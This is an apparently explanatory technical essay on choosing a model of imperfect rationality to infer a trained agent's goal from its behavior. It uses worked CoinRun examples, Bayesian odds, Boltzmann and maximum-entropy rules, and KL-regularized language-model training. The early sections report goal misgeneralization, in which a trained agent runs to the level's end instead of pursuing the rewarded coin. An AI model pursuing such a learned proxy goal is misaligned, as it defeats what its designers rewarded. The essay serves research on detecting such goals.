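# Choosing a Model of Imperfect Rationality When Predicting How an Agent with a Given Goal Will Behave

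## Why a goal alone does not predict behavior

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Economists infer car buyers' tastes from their purchases. Roboticists infer what a skilled driver cares about from recordings of the driving. AI safety researchers want to know which goal a neural network has learned in training, since nobody writes that goal into the network by hand. In each case, the investigator starts with some candidate goals, predicts how an agent with each goal would behave, and compares the predictions with what the agent did.

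Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its behavior, because real agents slip, misjudge, run out of time to think, or follow habits that no longer serve the goal. To get from "this agent wants the coin" to "this agent will go left with probability 0.9", the investigator also has to assume a *behavioral model*, a rule that takes a goal and a situation and returns the probability of each action. The same observation can be decisive evidence about a goal under one behavioral model and weak evidence under another.

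### Rewards, policies and values

Most work on goal inference describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choices. Skalse and Abate (2023) give the standard definition in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The process has a set of *states*, each a full description of the situation at one moment (in a video game, the positions of the player, the obstacles and the prizes), and a set of *actions* the agent can take. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each step from one state to the next, and a discount rate γ, above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

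An agent that collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has a return of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The *value* of an action is the return one should expect from taking that action now and following some policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and V(s′) is the expected return from there on. The policy followed afterwards is usually the best one available. A *goal hypothesis* is a reward function that, for the sake of a test, the investigator assumes the agent is pursuing. A *value gap* is the difference in value between two actions under one goal hypothesis.

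Suppose a prize worth 10 lies seven steps to an agent's left in a flat corridor, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the agent walks straight there, it collects the prize on its seventh step, for a return of 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3. If it first steps right and then turns round, it collects the prize on its ninth step, for a return of 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3. The value gap in favor of left is about 1. The wrong first step loses only this much because in this calculation the agent corrects it at once. An agent that kept going right would lose more, so even the value gap depends on an assumption about future behavior.

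### The coin and the right-hand end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only for reaching the coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks on such levels by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the goal its designers rewarded.

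*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result and also showed that a little variety in training removes the problem. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

"Go right" was only one of several guesses about the agent's goal, since the training coin always lay next to a wall and the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through it every time, which fits "go right" but not "go to the wall".

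Two goal hypotheses are enough to work out probabilities. Under the *coin goal*, the agent's goal is to reach the coin, wherever it is. Under the *rightward goal*, it is to reach the right-hand end of the level. Both hypotheses fit the training behavior perfectly. To tell them apart, an investigator can put the agent in a new situation with two options, one of which is to move toward the coin (*action 1*).

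In test A, the coin is to the left and the end of the level is to the right. If each is seven steps away in the corridor above and worth 10 under the corresponding goal, the gap in favor of action 1 is about +1 under the coin goal and about −1 under the rightward goal.

In test B, two routes lead to the right, and one of them passes the coin. An agent that takes the other route cannot go back for the coin. If the coin lies on the tenth step, an agent with the coin goal loses 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 4, by missing it. An agent with the rightward goal does equally well on either route.

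| Test | Layout | Gap for action 1, coin goal | Gap for action 1, rightward goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coin on the left, level end on the right | +1 | −1 |
| B | Two equal routes right, one past the coin | +4 | 0 |

The units of reward are arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles the gap between any two options but leaves the goal unchanged, so a gap of 1 is large or small only in relation to how the agent chooses.

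### What one step to the right is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise belief in the light of evidence. Langosco and colleagues write it for goals in this form, with τ for the observed behavior:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the *prior*, the investigator's belief in goal hypothesis R before the test. P(τ | R) is the *likelihood*, the probability of behavior τ if the agent had that goal. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to 1, is the *posterior*. With only two hypotheses, odds are easier to use. The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods.

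Suppose the investigator thinks the two goals are equally likely, puts the agent in test A, and sees it step right. To update on this observation, the investigator needs the probability of stepping right under each goal. The table doesn't contain these probabilities. It shows that stepping right is worse by 1 under the coin goal, but converting that difference into a probability requires a behavioral model.

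The simplest behavioral model is that the agent is optimal. Under this model, an agent with the coin goal never steps right in test A, and an agent with the rightward goal always does. The likelihoods of a step right are therefore 0 and 1, so a single step right refutes the coin goal. Even an investigator who began 99% sure of the coin goal becomes certain that it is false, and no later observation can change that, because zero times any likelihood is zero. If the agent then steps left in a second run of the same test, the probability of the rightward goal also falls to zero, and Bayes' rule can't be applied because it would require dividing by zero.

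Now suppose the agent slips 10% of the time, taking the better action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A step right then has probability 0.1 under the coin goal and 0.9 under the rightward goal. This evidence favors the rightward goal by 9 to 1, so an investigator who began at even odds now gives the coin goal a probability of 10%. One who began at 99 to 1 for the coin goal still favors it by 11 to 1. If slips are independent, a second step right would raise the evidence ratio to 81 to 1, whereas a step left would cancel the first step.

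The 10% figure does not follow from the coin or the level. A slip rate of ε gives odds of (1 − ε) to ε, so the same step gives odds of 99 to 1 at a rate of 1%, and 1 to 1 at 50%, where the step is uninformative. The phrase "slips 10% of the time" is also ambiguous. If a slipping agent picks between the two actions at random, it takes the wrong one only 5% of the time, and the odds become 19 to 1.

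In Test B, both routes are equally good under the rightward goal, so an optimal agent might take either, in any proportion, and the investigator needs a rule for ties before computing a likelihood. The slip model treats a gap of 4 the same as a gap of 1, although one would expect an agent to make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann rule, which makes more valuable options more probable.

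In CoinRun, an agent with no interest in the coin can still collect it more often than one might expect, because it often bumps into the coin while running right through a level. In a later study of the game, *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end and then tested it with the coin in random places. It collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The researchers think that the 3.63-point difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. If the baseline stands in for an agent that merely goes right, a collected coin can favor the coin goal by at most 1 to 0.555, or 1.8 to 1, even if coin-seekers always collect it. The agent's route is much better evidence, and the researchers saw it carry on to the right past the coin.

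Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the likelihood, and they mention two candidates. One is a formula from the maximum-entropy tradition, in which the probability of a whole course of behavior grows exponentially with its total reward. The other is to train a fresh agent on the reward R and use the frequencies of its observed behavior. The second option is appealing for a question about trained networks because it uses the errors that training produces instead of a guess about their form. However, they concede that it is intractable in practice. They computed the probabilities explicitly only in a small grid world with four possible moves, and they warn that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

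MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) encounter the same need in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where they ask how far a system counts as pursuing a goal at all. To judge whether a mouse with cheese on one side of it is seeking the cheese, one needs a model of what cheese-seeking would look like. A strictly optimal cheese-seeker would never go the other way, so strict optimality rules out a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Their solution is to construct a predicted policy for every level of competence, from useless to perfect, and judge the goal by the policy that best fits the behavior. This is more flexible than fixing a slip rate in advance, but one must then infer from the data how competent the agent is as well as what it wants.

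### Where the methods come from

Several fields arrived at this problem separately, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how their mathematics converged. In economics, Daniel McFadden put the study of discrete choice on a statistical footing in 1973, and Rust extended it in 1987 to choices that unfold over time. Economists met the zero-probability problem early, because people in the same observed situation choose differently, which a model of pure optimizers cannot explain. They proposed that people respond to things the analyst does not see, so a choice can be optimal for the person but look random to the analyst. In machine learning, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, which aims to recover a reward function from behavior assumed to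 be optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) replaced the search for a single reward function with a probability distribution over many. Cognitive scientists studied how people infer each other's goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) starts with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs the other way, perhaps because she changed her mind, finished an errand or is acting erratically. The paper models an observer who assumes that others plan approximately rationally and uses Bayes' rule to infer their goals from their actions. It compares the model's inferences with those of people watching animated figures move through mazes.

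Most of these methods were designed to model people, such as consumers whose preferences an economist wants to estimate or experts whose skill a robot should copy. Even for people, Skalse and Abate observe that the standard behavioral models are very simple, that real human data differ visibly from data generated with them, and that a model free of such error is out of reach except perhaps in narrow domains. A trained network makes errors for different reasons. For example, an agent whose every training level ran from left to right may never have learned to walk left properly. In test A it could then step right on every repetition even if it valued the coin. The second step right would then add no evidence to the first, and the odds of 81 to 1 would be unjustified.

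## Choosing the rule that turns a goal into action probabilities

A fixed slip rate makes serious mistakes as likely as trivial ones, and it doesn't specify how the agent chooses between equally good options. Several other rules avoid both faults by making better options more probable. They differ in what counts as better when the agent has more choices to make later and may get some of them wrong.

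### The candidate rules

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The *optimality* and *fixed slip rate* rules use only the ranking of these values.

*Boltzmann rationality* takes account of the size of the value gap:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b open to the agent. The *rationality coefficient* β sets how strongly the agent's choices depend on value. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the agent becomes optimal. The odds of choosing one action over another are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the first action's value minus the second's.

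In test A, with a gap of 1 and β = 1, an agent with the coin goal steps right 27% of the time and an agent with the rightward goal 73% of the time, so a step right favors the rightward goal by 2.7 to 1. In test B, where missing the coin creates a gap of 4 for the coin goal, an agent with that goal takes the coinless route 1.8% of the time. An agent with the rightward goal takes it half the time, so that choice favors the rightward goal by about 28 to 1. The 10% slip rule, with ties split evenly, gives 9 to 1 in test A and 5 to 1 in test B, so which test gives stronger evidence depends on the rule.

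Using Q* means making the odd assumption that an agent that errs now will never err again. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) describe a self-consistent variant in which the agent's values account for its own later mistakes. This definition is circular, because the action probabilities and the values depend on each other, and it can have more than one solution. Cundy and Filan noticed no problems from this in practice.

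*Maximum causal entropy* changes what the agent wants. The agent maximizes expected reward plus a bonus, equal to 1/β times the entropy of its own choice at each step. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how unpredictable a choice is. It is zero when one action is certain and log n when n actions are equally likely. Other things equal, such an agent would rather arrive somewhere with many acceptable things to do. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive its behavior from the *soft Bellman equations*, which with β written out are:

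Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × expected value of V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(β [Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s)])

One solves these equations backwards from the last step. For an ordinary optimal agent, V(s) would be the largest Q-value. Here it is the log of the summed exponentials, a softened maximum that is never below the true one and is well above it when several actions are about equally good.

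The *trajectory rule* skips the individual actions and scores whole courses of behavior:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β × return of τ)

This is the maximum-entropy formula that Langosco and colleagues mentioned as a possible likelihood. The probability of a single action is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that begin with it.

### One decision in two steps

Suppose an agent must first go left or right, and then leave through a door in the room it has entered. The left room has one door, with a prize worth 2 behind it. The right room has four doors, three with a prize worth 1 behind each and one with nothing behind it. Let β = 1, with no discounting.

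Going left is better by 1 for an agent that will choose well in the second room, so a Boltzmann agent over Q* goes left with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. In the self-consistent variant, the agent allows for an 11% chance that it will pick the empty door, which lowers the value of the room on the right to 0.89 and raises the probability of going left to 75%.

A causal-entropy agent values the room on the right at log(3e + 1), or 2.21, of which 0.89 is expected prize and 1.32 is entropy. The room on the left is worth 2, because it has only one door and so adds no entropy. The agent therefore goes right more often than left, even though it knows the best prize is on the left. The trajectory rule gives the same answer. The five trajectories have weights e², e, e, e and 1, and the one that goes left has 45% of the total.

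Now replace the four doors with a single door, behind which lies a prize worth 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing.

| Rule | Goes left, four doors on the right | Goes left, lottery on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 100% | 100% |
| Slip rate of 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Boltzmann over Q* | 73% | 82% |
| Boltzmann, self-consistent | 75% | 82% |
| Maximum causal entropy | 45% | 82% |
| Trajectory rule | 45% | 32% |

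The four-door column matters for inference even without a lottery. The alternative to the goal just described might be that the agent cares about none of these prizes. Under the Boltzmann rule, an indifferent agent goes left half the time, so a step left favors the prize goal by 1.5 to 1. Under causal entropy, an indifferent agent goes left only 20% of the time, because four of the five ways through are on the right, and the same step favors the prize goal by 2.2 to 1. The causal entropy predictions for both agents depend on the number of doors, and so on what the investigator counts as a door.

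### Why the trajectory rule misbehaves when outcomes are random

The lottery is worth 0.5 on average, compared with a sure 2, and the agent mostly refuses it under every rule except the trajectory rule. When outcomes are random, the trajectory rule multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its random outcomes. The weights are then e² = 7.4 for the sure prize, 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8 for gambling and winning, and 0.9 for gambling and losing, so the agent gambles 68% of the time.

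Those weights also imply that the agent wins 94% of its gambles, although the lottery pays out only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lets the agent choose the lottery's outcome, with a penalty for unlikely outcomes. Gleave and Toyer write this penalty as a log term in the exponent. An outcome with probability 0.1 is penalized by log 10, or 2.3, and 5 − 2.3 is still greater than 2. Raising β makes the problem worse because it scales up the rewards but not the penalty. At β = 3 the trajectory rule has the agent gamble 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% under the Boltzmann rule. An investigator who used the trajectory rule and saw the agent take the sure prize would conclude that it did not much value the larger one.

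The trajectory formula can go wrong in random environments because the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the entropy of the world's responses, so a distribution that maximizes it leans toward actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy counts only the unpredictability of the agent's own choices, given what it knows when it makes them. In a world without chance the two entropies are the same, and Gleave and Toyer prove that the trajectory formula then follows exactly from the soft Bellman equations, which is why the four-door predictions match. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024), a study of games with very many players, points out that earlier work had asserted the trajectory formula for random environments too. The correct version replaces the reward in that formula with the soft Q-function. A game whose monsters move at random and a conversation with a user both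 involve chance, so the trajectory formula isn't guaranteed to hold for either.

### Where the exponential comes from

The economists' idea that people respond to things the analyst does not see leads to the exponential form. Suppose the agent's value for each option is r(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is the unseen part, a random shock, and the agent always takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side, the difference between two of them falls below d with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). So the agent prefers a to b with probability

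exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, and larger shocks mean a smaller β. Economists call it the *logit* model and associate it with McFadden. Psychologists call it the Luce model, after Duncan Luce's 1959 work.

In a decision with several steps, the same assumption leads to causal entropy rather than to Boltzmann choice over Q*. An agent that will see its shocks before it picks a door expects the best of four doors to come with a favorable shock. For Gumbel shocks, the expected value of the best option is the log of the summed exponentials of the options' values, plus a constant that is the same in every room. Rawat and Rust show that economists' models of choice over time share these equations with soft Q-learning in machine learning. The agent in the four-door example would therefore behave the same whether it likes unpredictability for its own sake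 or likes having options when it learns its shocks.

The assumption is strong because it requires the shocks to be independent across options and repetitions, and equally large for every option. A persistent hidden influence, such as a standing dislike of walking left, violates it. The idea of a hidden influence also fits a network less well than a person, because the investigator of a network usually has its complete input. If the network always takes its highest-scoring action, it will do the same thing whenever it gets the same input, and the "shocks" can only represent differences between situations that the investigator has not worked out.

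Language models are a partial exception, since they usually do choose at random. At each step the network computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), divides the scores by the *sampling temperature* τ, and draws a token with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this is exactly a choice with Gumbel shocks, where the logits are the values and τ is the size of the shock. This is true of any model sampled this way, with or without a goal, because it restates how the sampling works. To infer preferences from the logits, Buchanan and Foster must also assume that each logit equals κ times the option's utility plus a shift common to all options, with the same κ for every prompt. The β for the supposed goal is then κ/τ, where the investigator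 sets τ but has to estimate κ.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from what the investigator does not know. Suppose all one knows about an agent is that on average it gets within ε of the best reward available. Many probability distributions over its options fit that description. The principle of maximum entropy recommends the one with the highest entropy, since any other would add information that nobody has. The problem is then:

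maximize −Σ p(c) log p(c), subject to Σ p(c) r(c) = max r − ε and Σ p(c) = 1

Attaching a multiplier β to the reward constraint and setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives log p(c) = β r(c) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann rule again. Expected reward increases with β (its derivative is the variance of the reward under the rule), so each ε corresponds to exactly one β. The multiplier is infinite at ε = 0, falls to zero when the agent does no better than random choice, and is negative for larger ε. At the largest possible ε, the difference in reward between the best and worst options, the agent always picks the worst.

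With two options separated by a gap g, the average error is g/(1 + exp(βg)). In test A, where g = 1, a slip rate of 10% means an average error of 0.1 and β = 2.2. In test B, an agent with the coin goal and the same average error would have β = 0.92. With β kept at 2.2, the average error in test B would be only 0.0006. The theorem fixes β for one set of options at a time, so using the same β in the next test needs a separate justification.

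Jeon and colleagues present this as a model of *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They say satisficing and Boltzmann choice are equivalent, which seems too strong. An agent that took any option above a threshold would choose evenly among the acceptable options and never take the others, while a Boltzmann agent prefers the best of the acceptable options and sometimes takes one below the threshold. The equivalence holds for an agent whose average reward equals the threshold.

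Gleave and Toyer derive causal entropy in a similar way. They start with measurable features of behavior, such as how many coins an agent collects, and look for policies whose average features match the demonstrations. From these they choose the policy with the highest causal entropy. The multipliers that enforce the match act as weights in a reward function. Gleave and Toyer also cite a guarantee that the maximum-entropy choice minimizes expected log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens, when an adversary may pick the true distribution from those that fit the data. This makes it a prudent choice for an investigator who knows nothing else about the agent. An investigator who knows something about the direction of the agent's errors can add that as a constraint, and the result is no longer a plain Boltzmann distribution.

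### Paying to depart from a default

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun's *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information-processing costs* (2013) puts the limitation in the agent itself. In Cundy and Filan's summary, the agent begins with a prior distribution over its actions and spends energy to turn it into a better one. The cost is proportional to the relative entropy between the two, also called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

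KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

It is zero when the new policy π equals the prior or *reference policy* π₀, and it grows as the two move apart. The agent chooses π to maximize

J(π) = Σ_a π(a) r(a) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

where λ is the price of a unit of divergence. To find the maximum, define the candidate

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ_b π₀(b) exp(r(b)/λ)

and solve it for the reward, which gives r(a) = λ log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + λ log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference policy inside the logarithms and leaves

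J(π) = λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so π* is the only maximum. If the agent has no habits, π₀ gives every action the same probability and cancels, and π* becomes the plain Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ.

An agent whose training levels all ran from left to right does have a habit of stepping right. Suppose its reference policy steps right 99% of the time, and let λ = 1. In test A, an agent with the coin goal now steps right 97.3% of the time and an agent with the rightward goal 99.6%. A step right therefore favors the rightward goal by only 1.02 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 under the plain Boltzmann rule. A step left favors the coin goal by 7.2 to 1, up from 2.7 to 1.

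The same mathematics describes a common way of training language models. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the procedure. Developers train a network to predict text, adjust it on example answers, fit a reward function to people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Where that last step includes a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, the objective is J, with whole responses y to a prompt x as the options, and the optimum is

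π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Like the trajectory rule, this rule scores complete courses of behavior. That does no harm while a model is writing an answer, because the environment only appends each token to the text, so there are no lucky outcomes for the rule to treat as the agent's choice. The optimum can also be written token by token. Let V be λ times the log of the average of exp(r/λ) over the ways the reference model might finish the text. The trained model's probability for each next token is then the reference probability times exp(ΔV/λ), where ΔV is the change in V from adding that token. If the model calls a search engine or waits for a user's reply partway through, the outcomes are partly random, and the expectation over the replies has to go inside the recursion, as in the soft Bellman equations.

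The prior-weighted form is convenient for inference because the investigator may have both the trained model and the starting model. Rearranging it gives r(x, y) = λ log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. Up to that constant, the reward is λ times the amount by which training raised the response's log-probability. If the trained model gives a response often but the starting model gave it just as often, the response is no evidence of a goal. This assumes that training reached the optimum, which real training only approaches.

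### When the probabilities stop tracking the preference

So far the values have been given, but investigators often want to estimate a parameter of the goal, such as how much an agent dislikes risk. That parameter can change the scale of the values as well as their order. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) show that this can cause serious problems in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018. They compare a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise with a sure payment of $5. They value an amount of money m by the standard formula m^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. An agent prefers the gamble when ω is below 0.19 and the sure payment when ω is above it.

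The probability of choosing the gamble should fall as ω rises. Under the logit rule with β = 1 it falls, and then turns round at ω = 0.75:

| Risk aversion ω | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of taking the gamble | 87% | 49% | 22% | 33% | 44% |

At high ω, the formula gives all amounts above a dollar nearly the same utility. The agent still prefers the sure $5 just as firmly, but the logit rule turns the small difference in utility into near indifference. As a result, someone who takes the gamble a third of the time could have a risk aversion of either 0.32 or 2. Someone who almost never takes it gets an estimate of 0.75, however cautious they are.

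Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens with either of the two usual families of risk preference, for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier, and for any independent, identically distributed shocks, Gumbel or not. Larger payoffs make it worse. They avoid the problem by putting the noise in the preference. In this *random parameter model*, the agent's ω varies randomly from one choice to the next, and the agent picks whichever option is best for its current ω. The probability of gambling is then the chance that ω is below 0.19, which falls as the average ω rises. On existing experimental data from 253 people, the standard model estimated risk aversion at 0.66 and the random parameter model at 0.75. Among the most cautious participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87 respectively. In principle the same anomaly affects impatience, but there the two models gave nearly identical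 estimates, 0.27 and 0.26.

Anna Conte and John Hey dispute this conclusion in *REDRUM*. According to the abstract, the distortion is real only under restrictive assumptions about the noise. If one estimates β along with ω, and all the choices share a common scale, β absorbs the shrinking differences. This is a fair answer to the table above, which holds β at 1, but it requires β to vary across candidate preferences. With a single pair of gambles and a free β, any ω above 0.19 fits any gambling rate below one half, so one needs varied choices to separate ω from β. Buchanan and Foster, who measure language models' attitudes to risk, avoid the difficulty by using a utility that is linear in the risk parameter, so the difference between two options never shrinks back toward zero.

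This arises with discounting as well as risk. In test A, under the coin goal, the gap in favor of stepping left is 1.0 when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but 0.19 at γ = 0.99 and 0.12 at γ = 0.5. A far-sighted agent loses little from a detour, and a very impatient one hardly values a prize seven steps away. At β = 1, the far-sighted agent steps right 45% of the time and the very impatient one 47%, so telling them apart would take thousands of trials.

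### Which rule suits which kind of training

A trained network usually comes with a record of how it learned to choose, unlike the people whose preferences these rules were built to describe. That record is relevant to choosing a rule, because some of the rules are the exact solutions of common training objectives.

Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, a 2017 reinforcement learning method that adds the policy's entropy to the reward so that the agent keeps trying every action. Its solution is the causal-entropy policy, and the developer chooses the weight on the entropy, which is 1/β. The soft Bellman equations are therefore the natural first guess for how a network trained this way will behave, including their prediction that it will favor rooms with many doors. Boltzmann choice over Q* has no comparable training method in these accounts. Its main advantage is simplicity, and it coincides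 with causal entropy in one-step tests.

Ordinary Q-learning estimates the values directly, so exploration has to be added separately. A common method, ε-greedy, applies the slip rule to the estimated values, so during training that rule is correct given the network's own estimates. If the developer turns exploration off for the test, the slips stop, and any remaining departures from optimality come from errors in those estimates. The agent repeats these departures whenever the same situation recurs, so neither a slip rate nor a Boltzmann rule describes them well.

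For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the prior-weighted rule is the best justified, since the starting model serves as π₀ and the developer set λ. Plain Boltzmann choice would attribute everything the model had already learned from text to its goal. Without a penalty, or after so much training that the penalty has little effect, the optimum moves toward pure reward maximization and the reference policy explains less.

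A network trained only to imitate is rewarded for matching the demonstrators' choices. If the demonstrators act optimally, and half want the coin while half want the end of the level, a perfect imitator steps left in test A half the time, whether the gap is 1 or 100. No single reward function with a fixed β produces that pattern, so a mixture of goals, each with its own rule, fits better.

The causal-entropy rule is the best match, but its mathematics gives the optimal policy for the training reward only in the situations the network trained on. The coin goal and the rightward goal agree in all of those situations, and the test takes place in a different kind of level. Applying the rule there assumes that a network with the coin goal would act as though it had trained on coins in levels of that kind. Training a fresh agent on each candidate reward would replace that assumption with data,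 but Langosco and colleagues found this impractical.

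## Choosing the options the agent is taken to be choosing among

Every rule in the previous section spreads probability over a list of options that the investigator has to draw up. In the four-door example, the causal-entropy agent's choice between left and right depended on how many doors the investigator counted. The Boltzmann rule has the same weakness even when the agent makes only one choice.

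### One formula for several kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues make the list an explicit part of the behavioral model. An *option set* C contains everything the agent could have done, including what it did. A *grounding function* ψ maps each option to the trajectory it stands for, or to a probability distribution over trajectories if the option leaves something open. The agent then makes a Boltzmann choice over expected reward:

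P(c | R, C) = exp(β × E[R(ψ(c))]) / Σ_c′ exp(β × E[R(ψ(c′))])

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. In their setting, a person chooses and a robot infers what the person wants. In a test of a trained network, the network chooses and the investigator infers its goal.

Grounding is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories, and many informative choices are not trajectories. A person who switches a robot off has not shown it a better route. The formula covers this case, and three others, as follows:

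| Evidence | Option set | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | Itself |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| Correction, by pushing the robot's arm | Every push the person could have made | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switch-off | Switch off, or do nothing | The robot halting where it is, or finishing its planned trajectory |

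Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. If the person minds, letting it finish is worth −1 and halting it is worth 0, so at β = 1 the person switches it off 73% of the time. If the person doesn't mind, letting it finish is worth 2, and they switch it off 12% of the time. Seeing the person switch it off therefore favors the hypothesis that they mind by about 6 to 1. All of this evidence comes from comparing switching the robot off with doing nothing.

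The person sees a list of options only in the comparison. In the other cases the investigator has to guess the list, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

In test A, the natural options are a step left and a step right. Jeon and colleagues cover this case with a variant that maps options to actions and scores them by Q*, which gives the earlier odds of 2.7 to 1 for one step right. The investigator could instead take two complete routes as the options, seven steps to the coin or seven steps to the end of the level. Under the coin goal, these routes are worth 5.3 and 0, so seeing an agent walk the whole way right favors the rightward goal by about 200 to 1. Scoring the same seven steps one at a time gives about 610 to 1. The choice of options also changes the predicted behavior. With routes as options, an agent with the rightward goal walks straight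 to the end 99.5% of the time. With steps as options, it does so only 21% of the time, because it can step the wrong way at each of the seven steps.

### Near-copies of one option

If an agent has two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the Boltzmann rule gives each a probability of one half. If the modeller then adds two more equally good routes on the right that barely differ from the one already there, each of the four gets a quarter, so the probability of going left falls from a half to a quarter.

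*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue that the rule does not suit trajectories. The rule came from the study of choices among distinct options, whereas possible routes form a continuum in which some regions are more crowded than others. The Gumbel derivation does not hold here, because someone who dislikes the right-hand side for a reason the analyst can't see will dislike all three routes there.

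Counting duplicate actions as separate options changes the evidence about the agent's goal as well as the predictions. Suppose that in test A three buttons move the character right and one moves it left, and the investigator counts each button as an option. At β = 1, an agent with the coin goal now steps right 52% of the time and one with the rightward goal 89%. A step right favors the rightward goal by 1.7 to 1, down from 2.7, and a step left favors the coin goal by 4.4 to 1. This can happen in real games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) uses the same 15 actions for CoinRun and fifteen other games, and some of the actions do nothing in some games. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018) lists seven actions for the earlier CoinRun, and *Augmenting Policy Learning with Routines Discovered from a Single Demonstration*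 (2020) cuts them to five "for the convenience of presentation".

Bobu and colleagues' remedy, called LESS, divides each option's weight by how crowded its neighborhood is:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s measures the similarity of two trajectories. It is largest when their features match and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. If the three routes on the right count as identical, each gets a third of its former weight, and the probability of going left returns to one half. This rule has the same form as the prior-weighted rule, with a reference policy that gives less probability to options that have many similar alternatives.

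To test LESS on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online and asked them to choose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% went left. The Boltzmann rule, adjusted for the first group's slight preference for the right, predicted 23%, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result is inconsistent with the Boltzmann prediction and consistent with LESS, although 37 people are too few to show that LESS is exact. Participants also favored one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted.

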